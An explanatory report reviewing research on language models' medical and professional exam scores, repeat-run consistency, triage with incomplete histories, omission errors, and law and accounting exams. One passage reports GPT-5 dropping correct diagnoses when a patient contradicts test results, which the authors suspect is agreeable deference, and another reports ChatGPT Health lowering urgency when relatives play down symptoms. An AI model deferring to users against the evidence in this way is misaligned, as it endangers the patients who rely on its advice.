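Diyasena and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on an official sample paper for the first part of the Royal College of Physicians membership exam, which British doctors need to progress in internal medicine. Between December 2025 and February 2026, they asked each of the 193 questions three times in Instant mode, which replies quickly, and three times in Thinking mode, which does more reasoning first. They used a new chat each time and disabled web access. Instant got 549 of 579 answers right (94.8%), and Thinking got 563 of 579 (97.2%). The historical pass mark is about 62%.

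Diyasena and colleagues do not report the share of questions answered correctly in every run, but it follows from their other figures. Instant's 30 wrong answers fell on 12 questions, and it got 9 of those wrong at least twice. It got the other 3 wrong once each, which leaves 27 wrong answers for the 9 questions, so Instant got those 9 wrong in all three runs.

Thinking answered each question three times. Its 16 wrong answers fell on 11 questions, 4 of which it got wrong at least twice. It got the other 7 wrong once each, so the remaining 9 wrong answers were on those 4 questions. It must therefore have got one of the 4 wrong all three times and the other three wrong twice each.

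| Calculated from the published figures | Instant | Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Right in all three runs | 181 questions | 182 questions |
| Wrong once | 3 | 7 |
| Wrong twice | 0 | 3 |
| Wrong in all three runs | 9 | 1 |
| All-runs-correct rate | 93.8% | 94.3% |

Thinking was clearly ahead of Instant on average accuracy, with 14 fewer wrong answers, but the two modes were practically tied on the share of questions they answered correctly in every run. Thinking made far fewer consistent errors than Instant but more intermittent ones, which a single run can easily miss.

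The comparison depends on about a dozen questions per mode, so a few different answers could change the pattern. Three runs are also too few to show that the answers to the other 182 questions are stable. Diyasena and colleagues found a statistically significant advantage for Thinking when they compared individual answers. But when they counted a question as correct only if a mode got it right at least twice, Thinking did better on six questions and Instant on one, a difference too small to rule out chance.

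### How other models did

Reasoning does not necessarily make models less consistent, despite the GPT-5.2 result. In *Consistency over accuracy*, Gürses and Ceylan (2026) asked eleven models 100 Turkish anatomy questions from a university physiotherapy course, three times each, in August and September 2025. OpenAI's reasoning model of the time was one of the two most consistent. It gave the same correct answer all three times on 98 questions and never repeated a wrong one. The table shows seven of the eleven models.

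| Model | Same right answer three times | Same wrong answer three times | Answer varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 Thinking | 98 | 0 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97 | 0 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 92 | 6 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91 | 1 | 8 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 85 | 9 | 6 |
| Grok-4 | 68 | 3 | 29 |
| ChatGPT-5 | 29 | 9 | 62 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 answered almost the same number of questions correctly every time. On the other questions, DeepSeek usually repeated its mistake, while Claude quite often gave a different answer when asked again, which would show the user that something was wrong.

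ChatGPT-5's poor result is less alarming than it might seem, because Gürses and Ceylan pasted all 100 questions into a single message. The model's accuracy fell from 84% on the first 25 questions to 29% on the last 25, and Grok-4 had a similar, smaller decline. The results are better evidence of how these models handle a very long message than of how they would answer one question asked three times.

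Faulty answer keys do not seem to explain why the models missed the hardest questions. In the first run, seven questions were each missed by at least five of the models. Two anatomy teachers who had not seen the official answers chose the official option on all seven.

Small models, which a hospital could run on its own computers, were much less consistent. The published version of *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials* (Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues, 2026) reports that small models were typically consistent on 50% to 85% of questions over ten repetitions. An earlier version put three medium-sized models at 96% to 99%, each at its best temperature. The small models tested were also much less accurate than recent ones. The best of them averaged 74% on MedQA, compared with nearly 92% for Qwen 3.5 9B in September 2026, so the 50% to 85% range may be too pessimistic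 for a hospital choosing a small model now.

Older models could give very different answers to the same question. In *The Lawyer That Never Thinks* (Alsagheer, Kamal and colleagues, 2025), six models answered bar exam and reasoning questions twelve times each over 30 days. One question was how likely a person is to have a disease after a positive test, given how rare the disease is and how often the test is wrong. The right answer is about 3%. In two attempts, a Llama model answered 85% and then 5%. GPT-4 answered 25% and then 26%, which is much more consistent but still far too high.

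*Artificial intelligence struggles to consistently evaluate scientific facts* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study from the Rutgers Business Review in which ChatGPT was also inconsistent. Mesut Cicek and colleagues took 719 hypotheses from business journals and asked ChatGPT ten times whether the research had supported each one. In mid-2025, it gave ten identical answers for 73% of the hypotheses and was right 80% of the time. Much of that accuracy came from a tendency to answer yes, as it correctly identified only 16.4% of the hypotheses that had failed. The 73% is a poor guide to consistency on exam questions, which have a settled answer, because nobody can reliably tell from a one-sentence hypothesis how an experiment turned out.

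To get questions without an easy answer, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme summarised 500 cases in which a panel of three federal appeal judges had split two to one. They asked each model 20 times, at a temperature of 0, which side should win each case. Claude 3.5 gave inconsistent answers on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. This is a strict standard, since one differing answer in 20 counted as inconsistent. The reasoning model o1 was inconsistent on 28%, but they tested it on only 50 of the questions and could not set its temperature to 0. A legal expert then read pairs of contradictory answers and found no unsound analysis in any of them, only differences in how they weighed the arguments.

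The models were mostly unstable on different questions. Of the 500 questions, 24 were unstable for all three main models, compared with about 12 expected if each model's instability were unrelated to the others'.

Repetition tests of newer systems mostly involve other kinds of work. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna marked 82 items twice against set criteria and gave the same verdict both times on 71. *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol often found different themes when they analysed the same customer comments again. Claude Fable 5's themes also became less stable as the number of comments grew from 100 to 5,000.

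Freyer and colleagues used exam questions, but they did repeated runs only on what they call decision models. These choose from a fixed list of options and give each a probability, without writing text. Over three runs on MedQA, each of the thirteen models gave the same answer every time on 92.3% to 100% of the questions.

For the best models, premise 2 nearly holds on exam questions with a clear answer and a short list of options. It holds much less reliably when the answer is a matter of judgement or the model must decide for itself what to mention, as is the case with many of a doctor's decisions.

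### Whether voting helps

An obvious remedy is majority voting, in which the software asks the same question several times and uses the most common answer. If each run is right with probability p, at least two of three runs will be right with probability 3p² − 2p³. Voting over three runs therefore raises accuracy from 90% to 97% on a question the model usually gets right, but lowers it from 33% to 26% on one it gets right a third of the time, and leaves it at zero on one it never gets right.

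Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, tested voting among five answers to each of 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. The six large models gave five identical answers on 89% to 95% of the questions. Voting raised GPT-5's score from 97.3% to 99.0% by correcting 18 first answers, without making any correct answers wrong. Ku considers the gains negligible and describes the large models' errors as deterministic, meaning they recur every time.

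GPT-5's results don't fit that description very well. A score of 97.3% means about 28 wrong first answers, and voting corrected nearly two thirds of them, which is hardly negligible if each error affects a patient. However, about ten errors remained after voting, and the other large models gained less. Voting corrected 13 of Claude Opus 4's first answers but changed 4 correct answers to wrong ones. For a small model, DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B, it corrected 98 answers and made 58 wrong.

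Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese reasoning model, earned the perfect score in Ku's title by answering all 77 questions of a recent test correctly, but its results varied between runs. In the voting experiment on the same test, its first answers included two mistakes, one of which remained after the vote.

On the physicians' exam, a majority vote over GPT-5.2's three runs would have given 184 right answers in Instant mode and 189 in Thinking mode. The average single run got 183 and about 188 right, respectively, so voting would have gained only about one question in each mode.

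### Declining to answer when runs disagree

Software can also answer a question only if all the runs agree and otherwise pass it to a person. On the GPT-5.2 results, this works well for Thinking mode. The software would have passed to a person the 10 questions where the answers were sometimes wrong, and answered the other 183 with at most one error. A typical single run of Thinking made about five errors.

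Instant mode would have gained much less. If it chose the same wrong option each time on the 9 questions it always got wrong, it would have declined to answer 3 questions and answered the other 190, including those 9. Diyasena and colleagues do not report which wrong options it chose. So the extra intermittent errors in Thinking mode have an advantage, because a clinic willing to ask three times can detect them. Diyasena and colleagues likewise advise learners to check a reliable source when answers conflict, though they did not test that advice.

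Pinhanez and colleagues tested a similar rule, which required a model to give the same answer in at least nine of ten runs. Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B, a small medical model, averaged 70% on MedQA at a temperature of 0.7. Under the rule, 79% of its answers were right, but it declined to answer 40% of the questions. A clinic would need someone else to answer those, and about one in five of the model's answers would still be wrong.

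The rule barely improved accuracy for the larger Llama-3.3-70B. At the lowest temperature, this model was consistent on 98% of the general-knowledge questions and answered 81% of those correctly, compared with 80.5% of all the questions. It gave the same wrong answer at least nine times out of ten on about 18% of all the questions. D'Amario and colleagues also found that high consistency did not indicate correctness in small medical models, the best of which answered only about a third of their specialist questions correctly.

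Taking a vote across repeated runs, or having a rule for handling disagreement between them, can catch an error only if at least one run gives a different answer. If the model has learned something false or always misreads a certain kind of case, all the runs may agree on the wrong answer. Similarly, averaging repeated readings from a bathroom scale that reads three kilograms too heavy removes the random variation but leaves the three-kilogram error.

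GPT-6 Luna Decisions, one of the decision models, gave exactly the same answers in each of three runs on MedQA, scoring 89.08% each time. In every run it left the same two questions unanswered and repeated its wrong answers to 137 others. *Measuring the Accuracy and Reproducibility of DeepSeek R1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet* (2026) tested three models on complex multiple-choice cases. Repeatability was 92% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 97.5% for GPT-4.1 and 100% for DeepSeek R1, but overall accuracy was 77.1%.

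A model's own estimate of its confidence can catch some repeated errors. When Luna Decisions gave its chosen option a probability of at least 90%, it was wrong on 26 of 979 questions, or 2.7%, compared with about 11% of all questions. The same cut-off worked badly for another decision model, Solar Decide Flash, which was wrong on 96 of the 752 questions that met it, or 12.8%. Freyer and colleagues note that the probability can also vary between runs. If a clinic accepts answers above 90% without review, the same answer might get 89% one day and go to a doctor, then get 91% the next day and be accepted.

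A model could also be allowed to say that it cannot decide. In *CliniCARE-Bench*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 16 AI systems this option in 750 cases that required searching a patient's records to answer a question about past care. The best system reached the right verdict in 76.1% of cases. All 16 were more likely to give a firm answer when they should have deferred than to defer when a firm answer was possible.

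Asking a different model might expose more errors than asking the same one again. Gürses and Ceylan found 23 anatomy questions on which at least one model gave the same wrong answer three times. On 11 of them only one model did this, so a second model would probably have disagreed. On the other 12, at least two models each repeated a wrong answer, and on one of those questions five models did. A second model can therefore expose some repeated errors, but agreement between two models is weaker evidence than agreement between two people who have learned and worked independently.

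### Doctors and judges contradict themselves too

It would be unfair to demand perfect consistency from a model if human experts don't have it. *Noise* (Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues, 2016) reports that when pathologists rated the severity of the same biopsy results twice, the correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.61. When software developers estimated on two separate days how long the same task would take, their estimates differed by 71% on average.

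Experts also often disagree with each other. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme could have used about 13,000 cases since 1950 in which judges on American appeal courts were split. When two members of Diyasena's team independently sorted GPT-5.2's errors by type, their agreement was 0.78, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. These figures compare different people, though, and two judges who disagree may each give the same answer when asked again.

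The objection works against anyone who would reject a model merely because its answers sometimes vary, but it does not show that models are at least as consistent as doctors. None of these repetition studies tested doctors twice on the same questions, and a severity rating leaves more room for variation than a choice between five options. A doctor would probably also give the same answer to a repeated exam question, if only by remembering the first one.

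People may also object to inconsistency for reasons besides the number of errors. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme recall a Virginia judge, James Shull, who lost his job for deciding a child custody dispute by tossing a coin. The parents were entitled to a decision based on reasons, even if a coin might do no worse than a judge on an evenly balanced case. A model that favours the mother in one run and the father in the next can give sound reasons both times, but chance still determines which parent wins. Chance also plays a part in court when the outcome depends on which judges hear the case, but a court's decision, unlike a model's single answer, usually comes with a right of appeal.

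Models compare least favourably with people when they repeat the same error every time. A doctor with a mistaken belief about a drug puts that doctor's own patients at risk, and a colleague may well know better. If thousands of clinics use the same model, they all get the same mistake, and asking again will not reveal it. But unlike a doctor, a model can answer the same case a hundred times with no memory of its earlier answers. If a clinic already knows the right answers, it could use repeated tests to find out which cases a model handles reliably before trusting it with any of them.

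## What happens when patients leave out facts and some errors cost more than others

An exam question contains the facts needed to answer it and has one best answer, and every wrong answer usually loses the same marks. In practice, patients often don't know which facts matter, and a doctor who sends home someone with a brain haemorrhage does far more harm than one who orders a scan that turns out to be normal. Premise 3 of the argument from exam scores is that a model stays competent when facts are missing, and premise 4 is that its work is then safe.

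Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues (2026) give an invented example in *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care*. A 41-year-old woman tells a chatbot that she has had a headache since yesterday. She doesn't mention that the pain peaked within seconds as she lifted a suitcase, or that it is the worst of her life. Those details suggest a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain that can be fatal. An exam question about this patient would include them, but a chatbot has to ask for them. It also has to triage patients, which means deciding how urgently they need care and where they should get it.

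### What happened when members of the public used the models

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 1,298 adults in the UK, run between August and October 2024. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions and revised them until they agreed on the right level of care for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

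Each participant worked through up to two scenarios as if they were the patient, chose a level of care and named the conditions behind the choice. Bean and colleagues randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Cohere's Command R+ (which searches the web before it answers) or whatever they would normally use at home. Most people in this last group, the controls, used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 responses.

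The researchers also gave the models the full text of each scenario, with no person in between. The models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. The control group did about as well as the model users on the level of care, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times theirs, though fewer than half of its answers included one.

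| Model | Named a relevant condition from the full text | Mentioned one in conversation with a user | Chose the right level of care from the full text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Information was lost in both directions. The models mentioned a relevant condition less often in conversation, partly because they did not have all the facts. Bean and colleagues read a random sample of 30 conversations and found that 16 users had left out necessary information in their first message. Nine of them never added any more symptoms. Users also missed much of what the models told them. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34.0% were correct, and users had to choose among them. Of the conditions that users finally listed, 38.7% were correct, which is only slightly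 higher.

The models also made mistakes. Two users described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage in very similar words. One was advised to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

The fall from 94.9% to about 69% in conversation is more relevant to autonomous practice than the further fall to under 34.5%. If the model itself decided where to send the patient, it would matter less whether the patient could name the diagnosis afterwards. The further fall matters for chatbots that advise people at home, because those people act on whatever they have understood. Some of it may come from the scoring, though. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, with no penalty for wrong ones, so longer lists were more likely to be marked correct. Users listed only 1.33 conditions on average. They were also not ill, and someone in real pain might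 describe it more or less fully.

The 56.3% weakens premise 3 in a different way, because these models were unreliable at triage even when given every fact.

Exam scores would not have predicted these results. Bean and colleagues selected 236 MedQA questions on the same conditions, and the models mostly scored above the 60% pass mark. Some model scores above 80% corresponded to user scores below 20%. The researchers also had GPT-4o play the patient in place of the participants. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and their scores on individual scenarios were unrelated to those of real people.

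### How newer models handle emergencies

All three models in the trial are now old. Two newer triage tests used written cases instead of members of the public, so they can show whether models have become better at triage but not whether people benefit more from using the models.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* describes a test with 60 cases, each presented under 16 conditions. The chatbot recognised classic emergencies such as stroke, but it recommended too little care in 52% of emergencies overall. It told some patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to see someone within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department. When family or friends played down the symptoms, its advice in borderline cases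 was much more likely to change, mostly towards less urgent care.

The other test had much better results. According to *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, ChatGPT-5.5 recommended too little care in 4 of 50 answers (8%) to high-risk respiratory questions, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 and Grok 4.1 in 11. The two tests used different cases, so we can't count the whole gap between 52% and 8% as progress. Even at 8%, one in 12 or 13 high-risk patients would get advice that was not urgent enough.

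### A thousand headaches with facts removed

Neither test varied how much the patient had said, but Auger and Scott (2026) did in *Medical errors in large language models revealed using 1,000 synthetic clinical transcripts*. They simulated 1,000 consultations about headache or facial pain, spread evenly over 33 diagnoses. A scripted doctor asked the questions, and a small language model answered as the patient, in styles that ranged from terse to rambling. The complete script covered 40 clinical features. Each transcript included 100%, 80%, 60%, 40% or 20% of them, so the sparsest had about eight.

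GPT-5.2 and the cheaper GPT-5-mini read every transcript, listed the possible diagnoses, and answered separate questions about tests, drugs and follow-up. With the complete history, GPT-5.2's list included the right diagnosis 97.5% of the time and GPT-5-mini's 84.9%.

| | GPT-5.2, all features | GPT-5.2, one fifth | GPT-5-mini, all features | GPT-5-mini, one fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answered that it was inappropriate to decide on a test | 5.2% | 13.8% | 3.5% | 7.2% |
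| Assigned an emergency to routine follow-up or self-care | 7.0% | 42.9% | 9.3% | 54.8% |
| Average number of diagnoses listed | 5.28 | 5.27 | 5.42 | 5.26 |

The tests in the first row were two kinds of head scan and a lumbar puncture, in which a doctor takes fluid from the lower back. Doctors typically use a lumbar puncture to look for a subarachnoid haemorrhage if the headache began between 12 hours and 14 days earlier. When the transcript included 40% or fewer of the features, both models advised against a lumbar puncture in every case within that window, even when they had listed the haemorrhage as a possible diagnosis. GPT-5.2 also assigned 23.5% of women with emergencies to routine follow-up or self-care, compared with 7.3% of men.

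The study's design made the task hard for the models. They could not ask the patient questions. They could decline to decide about tests, but they had to choose one of four levels of care for follow-up. Every transcript ended with a normal neurological examination, which is reassuring. Auger and Scott also made all 33 diagnoses equally common, so emergencies were far more frequent than among real people with headaches. A model that relied on the usual odds would do badly on these cases. Auger and Scott describe how a careful doctor responds to a sparse history, by asking more questions, ordering more tests and arranging earlier follow-up, but they did not give the transcripts to any doctors.

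Still, both models could always have chosen an urgent review within 48 hours, which is sensible when facts are missing. They chose it or the emergency department less often when they were given fewer facts. The percentages for emergencies imply that GPT-5.2's unsafe answers rose from 3 of 43 to 18 of 42, an increase too large to attribute to chance.

A doctor with few facts has to keep several possible diagnoses in mind. Models did worst at this in the study that HealthDay reported, *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026), often failing more than 80% of the time. The study gave 21 models 29 cases from a medical reference work one stage at a time, from the possible diagnoses through testing to the final diagnosis and treatment.

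That figure overstates the weakness, because Rao and colleagues counted a question as failed unless the model chose every correct option and no wrong one. A list with one omission failed just as a completely wrong list did. In their analysis of average accuracy, models scored about 21 percentage points lower on the early questions than on those about the final diagnosis. The researchers also left optional reasoning settings off, which may have held some models back. The early weakness appeared in model after model, so its existence is better supported than its size.

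### When the patient's account is wrong

Patients also say things that are untrue. Shen, Wu and Yu (2026), in *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy*, gave seven models 240 cases, first clean and then with changes such as irrelevant detail, emotional language or a patient who contradicts the medical findings. On the 40 clean cases about which problem was most urgent, five models each got 39 right.

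Models that had looked alike differed in how they handled the contradictions. In one case, blood tests indicated liver damage from alcohol, but the patient firmly denied drinking, and GPT-5 dropped the correct diagnosis. It reversed 27.3% of its correct judgements under such contradictions, compared with 15.0% for Qwen3-Max, 10.3% for Gemini 3 Pro and 5.9% for DeepSeek. Shen and colleagues suspect that GPT-5 deferred to the patient because it was trained to be agreeable. This is plausible, but they did not test it, and GPT-5's figure comes from only nine reversals.

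Extra medical training made one small model worse. Qwen3-8B reversed 27.3% of its correct judgements without this training, while a version with it reversed 50% (14 of 28). A hospital might reasonably have expected the medical version to be safer. However, all four large models reversed only about 5% of their correct judgements of urgency, so a messy account doesn't disrupt every kind of judgement.

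Models can also reason from made-up details. Sivanathan and colleagues cite a study in which researchers inserted an invented laboratory value, physical sign or disease into a prompt, and models reasoned from it in 50% to 82% of cases. In another study they cite, with 10,932 questions, average accuracy fell from 71.1% to 38.0% when researchers added a plausible falsehood. It's not obvious how much to hold this against the models, since a doctor might well believe a false laboratory value too, though reasoning about a disease that doesn't exist is harder to excuse.

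### Making the model ask

A model could make up for missing facts by asking for them, as a doctor would. Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026), in *SymptomAI*, tested this at Google with 13,917 users of the Fitbit health app who described their own symptoms. They randomly assigned each person to one of five versions of a chatbot, all built on Gemini 2.0 Flash.

- One version let the user lead the conversation, as ordinary chatbots do.
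- Two versions covered the standard topics that doctors learn to ask about, such as when the symptoms began and what makes them worse. One used fixed questions and the other could adapt them.
- Two versions chose their own questions but had to keep the conversation going for several turns. One gave a provisional list of diagnoses at every turn and the other only at the end.

Participants could report the diagnosis they had received from a health professional, and 1,228 did so. Breda and colleagues counted the chatbot as correct if this diagnosis was among its top five. All four interviewing versions were more accurate than the user-led one, by 27.57% on average. The versions with standard topics reached 77.5% accuracy and those that chose their own questions reached 72.1%, a difference that could be due to chance.

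For 517 of these participants, clinicians read the conversation and made their own lists. Other clinicians compared the lists without knowing who had written them. The chatbot's list was more likely to include the right diagnosis, with an odds ratio of 2.56. When the clinicians were confident of their own list, the two did about equally well, and the chatbot's advantage came from cases where the clinicians were unsure. The clinicians could not ask their own questions or see the patient, so the study compared how well each interpreted the chatbot's interview.

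The result is good evidence that part of the problem in the British trial can be fixed. It is also a reason not to use exam scores to judge premise 3. All five versions used the same model, with the same medical knowledge, and differed only in their instructions. An exam would have given that model one score, which could not have shown which version would get the facts from a patient.

The study doesn't establish how well the chatbot triages patients, because a list of five diagnoses doesn't show whether it would have sent an emergency to hospital. Fewer than one in ten participants reported a diagnosis, and some may have misremembered it. Asking more questions doesn't always help. Sivanathan and colleagues cite an earlier study in which prompting a model to gather more history lowered its accuracy by up to 11.3%.

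### How a more accurate system can do more harm

Suppose 1,000 people with a headache contact a clinic, and 10 of them have a bleed around the brain. The clinic can use either of two systems to decide who should go to hospital. Suppose also that a needless trip to hospital does 1 unit of harm and a missed bleed does 24.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Bleeds sent to hospital | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
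| Bleeds missed | 4 | 1 |
| Needless trips to hospital | 6 | 59 |
| Total errors | 10 | 60 |
| Accuracy | 99% | 94% |
| Total harm | 4 × 24 + 6 = 102 | 1 × 24 + 59 = 83 |

System A would rank first on an exam that gave one mark per patient because it makes a sixth as many errors, but it does more harm.

Which system does less harm depends on the weight, M, given to a missed bleed. System A causes 4M + 6 units of harm and system B causes M + 59, so B is better whenever M is at least 18. A is better if M is 10, while B causes less than half as much harm as A if M is 100. Needless trips matter too, since Sivanathan and colleagues point out that sending too many people to hospital crowds emergency departments and leads to more unnecessary tests.

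The same weights determine how likely a bleed must be before a patient should go to hospital. If the probability of a bleed is p, keeping the patient at home has an expected harm of p × M, and sending them has an expected harm of 1 − p. Sending them is therefore better when p is greater than 1/(M + 1), which is 4% when M is 24 and about 1% when M is 100. A system that acts on the most likely diagnosis will keep nearly all patients near these thresholds at home, because a diagnosis with a probability of only a few percent is almost never the most likely one.

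### What the models left out

The weight of 24 comes from NOHARM, a test in *First, do NOHARM* by Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) that weights mild, moderate and severe harm at 1, 8 and 24. They chose these weights because the ranking of the models stayed stable at nearby values, so 24 does not measure how much worse severe harm is than mild harm.

Wu and colleagues took 100 cases in ten specialties from real written consultations in which primary care doctors at Stanford had asked a specialist for advice. They altered details to protect the patients, then listed 4,249 possible actions for these cases, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. Three physicians rated whether each action was appropriate and how much harm could follow from taking it or leaving it out.

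In the study's newest version, from mid-2026, advice from 20 language models and four clinical products could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. The four clinical products, which search medical references before they answer, had the lowest rates. Omission errors, where a system fails to recommend something needed, made up more than 80% of the severe errors. Sivanathan and colleagues cite an earlier version, in which the highest rate was 22.2% and omissions were 76.6% of errors.

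Harmful recommendations were less common but did occur. One patient with advanced skin cancer had reacted severely to a cancer drug infusion and wanted to continue the treatment. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and referring the patient urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro advised going ahead with a slower infusion and drugs to reduce the reaction.

Omissions are particularly hard for human reviewers to catch. A reviewer can see a dangerous drug on the page but has to think of a missing test unprompted. Wu and colleagues point out that an incomplete answer from a trusted system looks just like a complete one.

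The rates probably overstate how often patients would come to harm. The marking program was strict and often counted an action as omitted if the model had implied it without stating it. Many of the omissions concerned advice to the patient or follow-up, which a doctor might add routinely. However, the test was easy in one respect. Wu and colleagues added missing details to some cases so that they contained enough information, which means they measured how safe the advice is when most of the facts are present. Even so, every model's scores fell when the researchers changed details that should not have affected the advice.

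Models may also leave out more on some subjects than on others. *IatroBench* (2026) scores the harm from omissions on a scale of 0 to 4. GPT-5.2 averaged 0.7 over ten scenarios labelled "golden hour" (emergencies in which the first hour is critical). It averaged 1.8 over nine scenarios on harm reduction (making risky activities such as drug use less dangerous). Claude Opus averaged between 0.5 and 0.7 on both. Most of these scores come from a single answer per scenario, so small differences mean little.

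The strongest point in the models' favour is that they compared well with the alternatives. Recommending nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of the NOHARM cases, a higher rate than any model's. Wu and colleagues also gave six cases each to 101 generalist physicians, who handled two without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked. Access to AI improved their plans, but physicians who used it still scored below many of the AI systems alone, partly because they left out useful suggestions the AI had made.

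The study supports the claim that a model can write a more complete plan than a generalist once someone has collected the facts. Someone who wants models to work without review could fairly cite that result, but premises 3 and 4 require more. The cases were ones that generalists find hard, since each began with a primary care doctor asking a specialist for help. The doctors also worked from a written summary and could not question or examine the patient.

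### The argument that passing exams does not show fitness for triage

In July 2026, Sivanathan and colleagues drew on much of this research to argue that language models are not yet safe for triage with little or no clinician involvement. Eight of the thirteen authors are affiliated with the company Atman Labs, and the paper declares no conflict of interest. It relies on published studies by other groups, so readers can check the evidence.

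They argue that an exam tests recall on questions that supply all the relevant facts, whereas safe triage depends on finding out what the patient has not said. When the history is sparse, a good clinician considers more diagnoses, orders tests more readily and delays a decision until more is known. Models have often done none of this. The studies that seem to show otherwise mostly left out the patients for whom it matters, for instance by sending emergencies elsewhere before the AI was involved. Exam scores and the existing studies therefore cannot justify letting models triage patients on their own.

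The conclusion is well supported by both the British trial, which used real people and old models, and the headache study, which used simulated patients and a much newer model. Some of the supporting claims go too far, though. Sivanathan and colleagues say that a licensing score "points the wrong way" when people use it to infer fitness for triage. That would be true if models with better medical knowledge were worse at triage, but GPT-5.2 was better than GPT-5-mini at both. An exam score gives little information about triage ability, which is reason enough not to rely on it.

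They also cite the headache study as evidence that models fail to ask for missing facts, but the models in it could not ask. The study does show that the models made firm decisions without those facts. Evidence about asking has to come from live conversations, such as those in the British trial. Breda and colleagues found that suitable instructions made a large difference there.

Their explanation of the problem is the weakest part. They say that models learn first to continue a text with its most probable words and then to give answers people like, and that neither goal accounts for the greater harm of missing an emergency. This is a reason to expect problems, but it doesn't show how a particular model will behave. The models in the respiratory test all learned to predict text, yet their rates of insufficient care for high-risk questions ranged from 8% to 22%. A developer could also add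 training that penalises missed emergencies more heavily than needless referrals.

Sivanathan and colleagues propose a better test of readiness, which would deliberately withhold facts from the model and penalise both missed emergencies and needless referrals, but missed emergencies more heavily. Before relying on simulated patients, the testers would have to show that results with them predict results with real ones. Bean and colleagues found that their simulated patients failed that check. The patients in the headache study have not passed it either, so a model that did well on those transcripts would still have to be shown to do well with real people.

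## Law, accounting and other office work after the exam is passed

Testing whether exam success carries over to real work is easier in an office than in a clinic. A chatbot can't examine a patient, but it can attempt the reading and writing of documents that takes up much of a lawyer's or accountant's day. Several groups have built tests from this kind of work, and on most of them, models that do very well in exams complete only a minority of the tasks properly. On one, however, they beat licensed accountants, and their results have improved fast.

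### What GPT-4's bar exam score meant

American lawyers must usually pass a bar exam before practising. The version that most states used in 2023 took two days. Half of the marks came from 200 multiple-choice questions, 30% from essays, and 20% from two practical tasks in which candidates used a small file of documents to write something like a memo. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it said the model had scored 298 out of 400, around the 90th percentile. Katz, Bommarito and colleagues reported almost the same score in *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2023), enough to pass in every state that used this exam.

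GPT-4's percentile on the bar exam depended on which test-takers it was compared with. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024), Eric Martínez argued that the 90th-percentile figure seemed to come from February sittings in Illinois. Many February candidates are retaking the exam after failing in July, and they score well below typical candidates. Martínez estimated where the same score would fall in other groups.

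| Comparison group | GPT-4's percentile overall | On the essays and practical tasks |
|---|---|---|
| February candidates in Illinois | about 90th | |
| July candidates | below 69th | about 48th |
| People taking the exam for the first time | about 62nd | about 42nd |
| People who passed | about 48th | about 15th |

The bottom row is the most relevant to practice, because clients hire lawyers who passed. Compared with them, GPT-4 was average overall and weak on the written part, which is closer to a lawyer's work than the multiple-choice part is. Martínez also questioned how Katz and colleagues graded the essays, so even the 15th percentile may be too high.

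GPT-4 is now an old model. In 2025, Blair-Stanek and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 the final exams from eight courses at the University of Maryland's law school, and it earned grades from B to A+. The perfect score Ku reported on the law school admission test came later still. A current model would almost certainly rank higher than GPT-4 among people who passed the bar. Martínez's analysis is still useful as a warning about percentiles, but it's no longer a good reason to think models write poor exam essays.

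The record in accounting and finance is similar. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Pass Accounting Certification Exams?* (2023), Eulerich and colleagues tested ChatGPT on practice questions for the certified public accountant (CPA) exam and three other accounting qualifications. GPT-3.5 averaged 53% and failed. GPT-4 averaged 85% and passed all of them when given sample questions in its prompt and tools such as a calculator.

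The chartered financial analyst (CFA) exams, for people who manage investments, have three levels. In *Reasoning Models Ace the CFA Exams* (2025), Patel and colleagues gave reasoning models 980 questions from mock exams, and six of them passed all three levels. The best scores were 97.6% on Level I, 94.3% on Level II and 92.0% on the written answers in Level III. Human candidates who do this well still need work experience in the field before they get the CFA charter, and American states likewise expect experience from a certified public accountant (CPA).

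### What the work adds to the exam

When a law firm partner asks for a memo on whether a client can leave a contract, the associate has to find the contract, notice that a later amendment replaced one of its clauses, and decide what the memo should cover. Unlike an exam question, the request doesn't include the relevant facts or a list of possible answers, and a mistake in one step can spoil later ones.

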